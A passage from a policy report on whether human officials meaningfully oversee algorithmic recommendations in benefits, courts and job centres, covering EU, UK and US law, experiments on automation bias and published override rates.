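Most of these duties fall on the supplier. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the agency must assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this division. It argues that bias also arises from the setting in which people work, which a supplier doesn't control, and that a duty to make someone "aware" of a bias is hard to enforce. In the Dana example, a supplier could satisfy that part of Article 14 by showing the official an on-screen warning about over-reliance, even if the agency kept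 giving him forty files a day.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, if the EU or a member state considers the second check disproportionate, it can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

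None of this binds Dana's agency yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits. Systems already running by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a benefit-scoring system this month could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applies.

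The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has published a more demanding account of oversight, as practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law. It counts oversight as meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, so a power to intervene is not enough. It rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises the system. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants agencies to presume that the decision is automated and design their checks accordingly. It also rejects the assumption that a system will pass on the cases it can't deal with. In an example close to Dana's case, it says a benefit system should recognise when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and pass the case to a person. Dana's agency passed her case to a person, but with a refusal already filled in.

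The EDPS also doubts that officials with formal authority always feel able to use it. Some fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves right, and others assume that the system draws on more knowledge than they have.

### Ministers, officials and computers in Britain

British law has long treated some decisions by officials as their minister's. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official, not the minister, had made the order. The Court of Appeal ruled that the official's decision was the minister's own, because ministers have too many functions to perform each in person and answer to Parliament for what officials do in their name. A minister who gave an important decision to someone too junior to make it competently would also have to answer to Parliament for that choice.

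This principle has limits. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's 1970s convictions for trying to escape from detention, because the secretary of state had not personally considered the order to detain him. It is also unclear how far *Carltona* covers software, since the court in that case was discussing officials, whom a minister can choose, instruct and discipline. Parliament removed this doubt for social security with a 1998 Act, which in effect deems a computer's decisions to be the minister's if one of the minister's officers is responsible for operating the computer.

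Data protection law provides the second test. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Agencies and companies may now make significant decisions by computer alone, though tighter conditions apply if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations and challenge the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, counts the change among Britain's largest departures from EU data protection law since Brexit.

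The section 80 safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", beyond requiring anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The test gives agencies a reason to overstate their officials' role. If the official's click on Dana's refusal counts as meaningful involvement, she keeps her ordinary right of appeal but loses the safeguards, including the right to information about the automated decision.

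The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in its AI guidance, much of which predates the Act. The ICO says reviewers should take an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the data and any other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated. By that standard, the official with one payroll entry on his screen was probably not meaningfully involved.

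Ministers could change that answer by making regulations under the Act that declare whether there is meaningful human involvement in the kinds of case they describe. They could rule out approvals by officials who see only a score, or declare that any approval by a trained official is enough. Both Houses must approve the regulations under the "affirmative" procedure, but neither can amend them. For police and other law enforcement bodies, the regulations can also rewrite the section of the Act that contains the test.

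The intelligence services face a much looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. Dana's official had that opportunity, so under this rule his decision would not count as entirely automated, even though he lacked the time to use it.

### What Parliament could do about the code of practice

The April 2026 regulations require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, but they don't change the legal test. In a letter to the Commons science committee, summarised by Beyond the Vote in *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), the minister, Ian Murray, said the code would be authoritative but not binding. The regulations don't define AI, and they leave most of the code's content to the ICO, apart from requiring guidance on children's data.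 The code won't cover the intelligence services.

The UK Parliament lists these regulations as "made negative", meaning either House could annul the signed text by passing a motion within 40 days, not counting longer recesses. Members could not amend the regulations, for example to require a minimum review time or published override rates. Because the government controls most of the Commons' timetable, a motion to annul may never be debated. The Commons last annulled an instrument this way in 1979.

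Annulment would also have been a poor way to get stronger rules in this case, because it would have removed the ICO's duty to write a code and left section 80 unchanged. Members have more to gain from the draft code, which must also be laid before both Houses and which either House can block. A committee that takes evidence while the ICO is still drafting could press for details that Parliament can't insert later.

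### Evidence and reasons in American law

American courts have considered what the official named in a statute must do in person. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), brokers at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the secretary of agriculture had fixed their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence. Congress had assigned him the decision and required a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could gather, sift and analyse the evidence, but the secretary had to consider it before he decided. On that reasoning, an official may use a computer's summary of the evidence but may not simply adopt the computer's conclusion.

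The duty proved hard to enforce. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Supreme Court disapproved of the way lawyers had questioned the secretary about how he reached his decision, and courts have since allowed such questioning only in exceptional cases. In Australia, by contrast, the court decided *Pintarich* in the tax office's favour because of the officer's testimony about his own thoughts. Neither approach does much to help a claimant who suspects that an official approved a recommendation without considering it.

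*State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case on risk scores in sentencing, requires judges who consult a score to explain in the written record which other factors independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also warn them that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned how it classifies minority offenders. An appeal court can check that the judge gave an explanation, but it can't tell whether the judge chose the sentence after seeing the score and found the other reasons afterwards.

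The main current rules for federal agencies are in a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. An agency can't avoid the label by having a human approve the output, because the test is how much the decision depends on that output. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training the staff who operate them and providing human oversight and appeals. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing. Congress did not write the requirements, and a later administration could withdraw the memorandum without its approval.

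### The tests compared

The table sets out what each body of law expressly requires of the human in the process.

| Rule | Authority | Information | Competence | Time | Record of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian deeming provisions | A named office-holder, often with power to substitute | None stated | None stated | None stated | Depends on the Act |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human who can intervene | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
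| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard or reverse the output | Understanding of the system's limits and output | Competence and training | "Support" only | None in these articles |
| British Act with ICO guidance | Authority to disagree (guidance) | All the data and other relevant factors (guidance) | Competence to disagree (guidance) | None stated | Evidence of genuine assessment (guidance) |
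| American cases and memorandum | The official whom the statute names | The evidence, which staff may summarise | Training for operators (memorandum) | None stated | Reasons apart from the score (*Loomis*, for judges) |

The column for time contains almost no requirements. Dana's official has forty files in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, or about eleven minutes each. If managers cut that to two minutes, they would breach none of the express requirements, although a regulator might conclude that the involvement was no longer meaningful. Time is also the easiest item for an outsider to check. An auditor can compare the number of decisions with the hours that staff worked, whereas finding out what an official understood takes much more effort.

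The authority column is the fullest, because authority is easy to write into law: Parliament only has to name someone.

### Whether a name secures responsibility

The case for naming an official starts with Pintarich, who was left with a letter that three judges read in his favour but that nobody, in law, had decided to send. A provision that deems a named official to have made the decision closes that gap. It also tends to place responsibility at a senior level, which makes it harder to shift blame onto junior staff, the danger that Green described. The Australian model names a minister, a secretary or a chief executive, who can pay for testing, switch a system off or refuse to buy it. Because they will have to answer for every output, they have a strong reason to ask about the error rate before launch.

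People are already held responsible for decisions they never saw. *Carltona* rests on that idea, and ministers have answered for the work of thousands of officials for generations.

The opposing argument is that a minister can expect officials to notice and report when a rule produces absurd results, whereas a scoring system will apply a bad threshold to every claim without flagging the problem. The law may treat a secretary as having made 20,000 decisions in a week, but the secretary may have received no warning that a thousand of them were wrong. If a committee then forces the secretary to resign, it may feel that it has done its job, even though the threshold is still 70 and the supplier still has its contract. The EDPS warns against using the human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions, and senior officials can be used this way just as junior ones can.

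Deeming provisions also don't address recommendations. The law already treats Dana's official as the decision-maker, however little he could see. Stressing his personal responsibility could make his decisions worse, because a mistaken override is visibly his own, whereas he can point to the system's recommendation if he follows it. It would take experiments to find out whether officials respond this way.

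The two sides disagree mainly about whether the named person could have known. That depends more on the person's legal duties than on being named. If the statute only names a secretary, the secretary may be telling the truth when they say they were never told. A secretary can't plausibly claim not to have known if they have to test the system before use, receive its error and override rates every month, and send those rates to parliament. A committee would then also know which figures to ask for.

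The Australian guidance calls for transparency requirements and safeguards alongside automation clauses, but only for systems that decide. To give Dana the same protection, a legislature would have to extend those duties to systems that recommend, and place them on the people who set the threshold and the workload as well as on the official who approves the recommendation.

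## Experiments on whether officials correct wrong recommendations

Ministers often assure a legislature that an official checks every AI recommendation. This check protects the people affected only if officials notice the wrong recommendations. Experiments can test whether they do, because the researchers know the right answer to each case in advance.

The experiments also measure the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject correct recommendations. Both matter to a committee because officials can add more errors than they remove. The invented agency sends out 20,000 notices a week, 1,000 of them wrong. Suppose its officials catch half of the wrong notices but also overturn 3% of the 19,000 correct ones. They remove 500 errors and add 570, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without their review. A minister could still truthfully report that officials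 caught 500 errors in a week, without mentioning the 570 they added.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The experiment closest to officials using a language model involved people who help the public apply for benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 also saw a suggested answer, with reasons, for every question. Language models wrote the suggestions, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

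Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate suggestions (53% to 73% right) did 8 percentage points better, and those with nearly perfect ones did 27 points better. These averages don't separate the effects of right and wrong suggestions. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so Gosciak and colleagues could compare results on the same questions. The last column below, derived from their figures, gives the share of suggestions that must be right before the chatbot does more good than harm.

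| Difficulty | Right answers, no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 45, so the chatbot helps on balance only if it is right more than four times for every time it is wrong. That ratio is rough because only four questions were easy, but it suggests that recommendations can do harm on routine points that staff already know, even if they improve results overall.

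The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and the caseworkers agreed with it about equally often however accurate it was. They also ignored useful advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, whereas Dana's official could phone her employer if he had time. The researchers also chose the most plausible of their wrong suggestions.

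### Soldiers who decided first

An official who sees a recommendation immediately may never form an independent view. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which everyone decided before seeing any advice. The 236 participants, US Army cadets at West Point, had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

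In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by looking carefully. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, cadets changed an estimated 8% of their answers to match it, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public paid almost no attention to that description.

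Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their aversion, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. Judging by the number of trials, these appear to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, which may explain why they did better, but the experiment did not test the effect of training. The cadets also took part three years after the public and were better at recognising aircraft in practice rounds, although the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for recognition skill.

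### Professionals with a discriminatory system

Legislators also rely on officials to stop a system from discriminating. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether people do this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had each professional choose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

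About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a machine-learning system that used the applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest used a fairer version that left out both. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned users of the first that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion.

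The recommendations nevertheless changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory system favoured men. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the bias towards Germans. So a small but consistent influence can produce discrimination over many decisions, even if people often disagree with the system. A committee shouldn't take frequent disagreement as proof that officials are filtering out a system's bias.

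In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### Stereotypes and Dutch civil servants

Earlier research had suggested that people may accept advice when it fits their prejudices, which is known as selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for both this and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to follow.

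The researchers told half the participants that a machine-learning system had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. They defined automation bias as trusting the system more than the consultants.

| Participants | Followed the computer's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

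None of the three groups showed automation bias in this sense, and the civil servants trusted the computer less than the consultants. In the second experiment, participants let the teacher with the lowest score go in 12.3% of cases when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch one. This gap did not differ significantly between human and computer scores. The evidence for the gap is thin, since it only just passes the usual statistical threshold on the more lenient test that the researchers had planned.

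The civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan surname go. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a benefits scandal that involved a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them more careful. That is plausible, because civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms did not trust the computer significantly less than the consultants. But nobody ran the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so it can't show how much they changed.

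### Risk scores in court

Much of the other early work used risk scores for criminal defendants. In a 2019 experiment by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, lay people predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately with a score than without one, but less accurately than the score alone. They relied on the score more when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white defendant.

In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen tested whether better predictions lead to better decisions by having 2,140 lay people decide whether to release defendants before trial or grant government loans. Participants who saw a risk score gave risk more weight. In the loan task they became more cautious and gave 8.3% less aid. In the pretrial task the change widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. A similar effect could hurt Dana even if her score were accurate, because an official who sees a number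 for the risk of overpayment but none for the risk of eviction may give overpayment too much weight.

A randomised trial led by the statistician Kosuke Imai tested a pretrial risk score in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score is a points formula based on a defendant's age and record, and the judge saw it in randomly chosen cases. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not change significantly. Judges would often have reached the same decision without the score, so the 70% doesn't measure its influence. Errors are also hard to count, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

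### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a computer's advice with a human's, whereas Gosciak and colleagues compared getting advice with getting none. People could trust a computer no more than a human consultant and still accept wrong advice from both.

The evidence participants had probably explains more. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation next to the score, and nearly nine in ten rejected the score. The cadets had seen the aircraft. The caseworkers had only their memory of the rules, and wrong suggestions halved their accuracy. Dana's official falls somewhere between these groups, with one payroll entry that seems to support the recommendation.

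Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The caseworkers' agreement with the chatbot did not depend on its accuracy, but they answered only 45 questions and had little chance to learn how accurate it was. An official who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right may stop looking for mistakes.

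The time and effort a correction takes also affect whether people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, as it would for Dana's official.

Researchers know less about how blame affects officials' decisions. Kahn and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. This fits the concern that an official feels safer leaving a recommendation alone than overriding it. None of the main experiments discussed here varied who would take the blame for a mistake, so they can't show how strong the effect is.

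Some of the disagreement may come from using lay participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on online workers who had no stake in the task, while the four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. But the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. Years of experience also made little difference among the Los Angeles caseworkers.

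Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is therefore a reasonable starting point for a legislature, but the size of the problem depends heavily on the task. An agency can't assume its officials will do as well as the cadets or as badly as the caseworkers.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the remedy legislators mention most, but their record is mixed. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each fact affected every recommendation. The discriminatory system's screen could show plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female", yet the professionals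 followed that system as often as the fair one. All of them saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without any.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence that warnings about a system's limitations help, citing tests of the kind of warning that *Loomis* requires and other work. They add that warnings may make people distrust good advice. Confidence scores may also fail to improve accuracy if people and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

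Deciding before seeing the advice is more promising, but the cadets' results don't prove that it works, because everyone in that experiment decided first and there was no comparison group. Spatola's own research gives some indirect support. It found that systems that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them think through a problem, led to greater reliance over time, and people then missed even obvious errors. The drawback is that the system may save officials little time if they have to work out every case before they see its recommendation.

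Training might explain the cadets' better results, but a proper test would assign training at random. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, with or without biased recommendations from a simulated AI. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell 13% with one of the interventions, a short test of participants' own unconscious associations taken beforehand.

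The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, along with clearer rules on when to override. Both recommendations address points the professionals raised in interviews, but the Joint Research Centre did not test either.

### What a laboratory task leaves out

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. Conditions in the controlled studies differ from those in a benefits office in several ways that affect how far the results apply there.

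Wrong advice is much more common in experiments than in practice. Up to 47% of the suggestions shown to the caseworkers were wrong, whereas an official who handles forty files a day with a system that errs 5% of the time would see about two wrong recommendations a day. The experiments are also too short to show how months of mostly correct recommendations affect someone's attention. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes.

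These experiments also didn't give participants a backlog or a manager who counts closed files. Those that paid participants for accuracy can't show what people do when their employer rewards speed. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for officials to accept recommendations without much scrutiny. An official who spends half an hour establishing that Dana's wages were paid late may miss that day's target, and the agency may never record that he was right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of staff who have such targets.

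However, officials at work can consult colleagues, manuals and claimants, and may take more care when a real family's rent is at stake. People may hide their prejudices in a survey experiment, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge, so selective adherence could be more common in offices than in their results.

Offices also have no set of known correct answers to check decisions against. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that for many decisions, people disagree about what the correct, unbiased outcome would be. This makes it hard to prove that a recommendation misled an official. The problem is smaller for questions of fact, such as the date an employer paid Dana's last wages.

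To answer questions like that, an agency could plant test files with known answers in officials' normal queues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training, but none of the experiments described here planted them in live work. If officials caught 120 of 200 planted wrong recommendations, the agency could estimate that they catch between 53% and 67% of similar errors under their usual workload. It would also need to plant correct recommendations to find out how many of them officials reject.

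## How often officials override deployed systems

An agency can usually calculate its override rate, the share of recommendations that officials changed or rejected. Published rates range from under 1% in Polish job centres to about two-thirds in Kentucky's courts. Neither figure by itself shows whether officials improved the decisions.

The best-documented cases are no longer current, and most involved systems that followed fixed rules or added up points. These cases are good evidence of how officials treat recommendations in practice, but weaker evidence of how they treat recommendations from language models, which give reasons as well as a result.

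### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, every public job centre in Poland used a score, calculated without machine learning, to sort unemployed people into three groups. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, reconstructed the scoring from ministry documents that had leaked or that a court had made public. The software took eight answers from the person's registration, and a counsellor chose the other sixteen from fixed lists during an interview. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points. A total above 22 put someone in the second group, and above 59 in the third. Women received one point automatically, so a man with 59 points would be in the second group and a woman with otherwise identical answers in the third.

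The second group could apply for the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People in the third group had no right to the regular programmes, and job centres seldom ran the alternatives. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. People in the third group did get free health insurance without having to look for work, so some may have preferred to stay in it.

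Counsellors had to record detailed reasons only if they chose a different group from the computer's. In early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they overrode just under 1 in 100 results; 0.58% is often quoted. They mostly lacked time to consider the result, and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share of corrected profiles below 4%.

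Nobody seems to have had a reliable national figure for how often Polish job-centre counsellors departed from the system's score while it was running. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal noted in *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018) that there was no complete, current information on this, and cited a 2015 survey of 35 job centres by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group. Some centres changed results fairly often on the counsellor's initiative, while others almost never did, or did so only if the unemployed person asked in writing. Centres with similar numbers of unemployed people also differed considerably, so an average would have been a poor guide to any one centre.

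In a ministry survey of all the job centres, nearly 45% of respondents said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, while almost 35% found it useful. The low override rate therefore did not mean that staff trusted the system.

The recorded rate also left out cases in which counsellors changed the result through the answers they selected. Counsellors matched what people said to fixed lists, and the software accepted only one main reason for registering. If someone said she had registered to get help from social services and to find work, the counsellor had to choose between the first reason, worth 5 points, and the second, worth none. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors sometimes used their choice of answers to influence the score. Counsellors did not have to justify this in writing, and the system would record the outcome as an accepted recommendation.

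### What the Polish parliament did not know

The Tribunal case was about who had the power to set the rules for profiling. Parliament had let the labour minister decide by regulation how job centres should profile people, including which personal data they would use. The Tribunal ruled unanimously that this violated the constitution, which requires such matters to be set by statute, and ordered the provision to lapse after twelve months. It rejected a second complaint that people could not appeal separately against their profile. The speaker of the lower house had already conceded the first point on parliament's behalf in 2017, while still calling profiling necessary.

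Members had tried to look into the system earlier. In August 2014, the ministry answered a parliamentary question by defending keeping the questionnaire off official websites, arguing that unemployed people might learn which answers to give. Panoptykon later obtained the questionnaire and the scoring rules after suing the ministry.

Internal ministry documents show that the designers had adjusted the formula so that roughly 20% of people would fall into the first group, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. They later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people. Counsellors' overrides changed a smaller share on any of the published figures. Members had missed these adjustments, which questions about overrides alone would not have revealed.

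The targets also make it hard to define a wrong recommendation. Counsellors could correct a mistaken answer about someone's education, but they had no independent standard for judging whether a person with 59 points needed different help from one with 60. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, after the ruling and criticism from the state audit office.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

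Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide many cases without a human. MiDAS used fixed rules to compare claimants' statements with employers' records, and treated some discrepancies as fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

The agency later reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, by Robert Charette in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (2018), reports the results. The last column below is calculated from the percentages.

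| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The figure of 93% that appears in many accounts comes from an earlier review of 22,427 findings by software alone.

The error rate was half as high in cases with some human involvement, but that involvement may not explain the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Those that reached a person may have differed from the start, for example because the claimant had replied to the agency's questions and given staff something to check. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from an investigation to a brief look at the screen. Even if human involvement caused the whole difference, staff still took part in nearly 10,000 wrong accusations of fraud.

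Software alone made 64% of this system's findings, and no official had a chance to reject them, so an override rate would have covered only the rest. A legislature therefore needs to know how many cases reach a person before it asks how often that person overrides the software. The person may also lack the power to do so, as assessors did with an Australian aged-care tool.

### Judges who kept their own habits

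In 2011 the Kentucky legislature required judges to consider a risk score, calculated from a points-based checklist, before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. The law made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could override this default if they gave a reason.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the change. If judges had followed the default, about nine in ten defendants would have gone free immediately without paying bail. Only about three in ten did, so judges overrode the default for roughly two-thirds of the people it covered. The law initially changed how judges set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also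 rose.

The default was a policy choice by the legislature, so these judges, who overrode it about two-thirds of the time, may have disagreed with the policy rather than the estimate of risk. For a committee worried about rubber-stamping, a high override rate does not necessarily mean that judges are correcting errors. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores, a difference that an average rate would hide.

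Polish counsellors and Kentucky judges both had to give reasons for overriding the computer's result, but they used their power to override it very differently. Judges are independent and have no supervisor who counts closed files. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) returned to the Polish case in *How Context Matters* and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how staff oversee a system. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention, which most laboratory experiments also measure.

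### Hotline workers who noticed something wrong

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline has the most encouraging record. Since August 2016, workers who answer calls have seen the family's risk score when deciding whether the county should investigate. The county investigates families with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves a decision not to.

A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the inputs to its scores, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

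This evidence is unusually good because the errors arose in live work and the researchers could identify them afterwards. It counts against a strong reading of Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, whereas the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment had only their memory of the rules. However, the study tested only whether workers noticed one kind of fault, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction. Although workers rejected the faulty scores more often, they did not reject all of them.

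The overall rate was also high. Workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time in the tool's first years, according to Carnegie Mellon University researchers cited by the Associated Press in 2022. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, compared workers' decisions over four years with what the scores alone would have produced. It found that workers reduced the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children from 20% to 9%. Overrides in Kentucky had worked against Black defendants, so a committee needs to know whom overrides help or harm as well as how often they happen.

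Newer field evidence is thin, especially from benefits offices. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) drew on a workshop with American officials, advocates, experts and benefit recipients. They say there is little research on what human oversight should look like in practice, and that existing studies don't establish which methods suit benefits programs. They argue that reviewers need time and support to overturn a result, but that agencies often buy these systems to get through more cases with less work. They advise agencies to monitor whether their own oversight arrangements work as intended.

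### The arithmetic of an override rate

The share of errors that officials correct can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. At Poland's override rate of 0.58%, officials at the hypothetical agency in the table, which sends 20,000 debt notices a week, would change 116 recommendations a week.

| Wrong recommendations | Number a week | Largest share that 116 overrides could correct |
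|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 11.6% |
| 0.5% | 100 | All of them |

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, officials miss at least 1,884 errors a week, even if every change they make corrects an error. If only one in 200 is wrong, the same override rate could be adequate. It could also be harmful, because the rate would be the same if officials had changed 116 correct notices and none of the 100 wrong ones.

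A higher override rate does not show that officials are improving decisions either. The officials in the earlier example, who corrected 500 of the week's 1,000 wrong notices but made 570 correct ones wrong, had an override rate of 5.35%. Another group with the same rate could correct many more of the wrong notices and introduce far fewer errors.

| | Wrong recommendations corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
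|---|---|---|---|
| Poor review | 500 | 570 | 1,070 |
| Good review | 1,000 | 70 | 70 |

The second group removes nearly all the errors, yet a minister could report the same override rate for both groups. A legislature that set a minimum override rate might increase errors, since officials could meet it by changing correct decisions.

An agency can also calculate its override rate with whichever denominator suits it. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 claims a week, pays 16,000 automatically and sends the other 4,000 to officials, who overturn 40 of the system's proposed refusals. The override rate is 1% of the claims officials saw but 0.2% of all claims. Neither rate includes mistakes among the 16,000 automatic payments.

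### The figures a legislature should request

A committee needs four sets of figures, all for the same period and the same version of the system.

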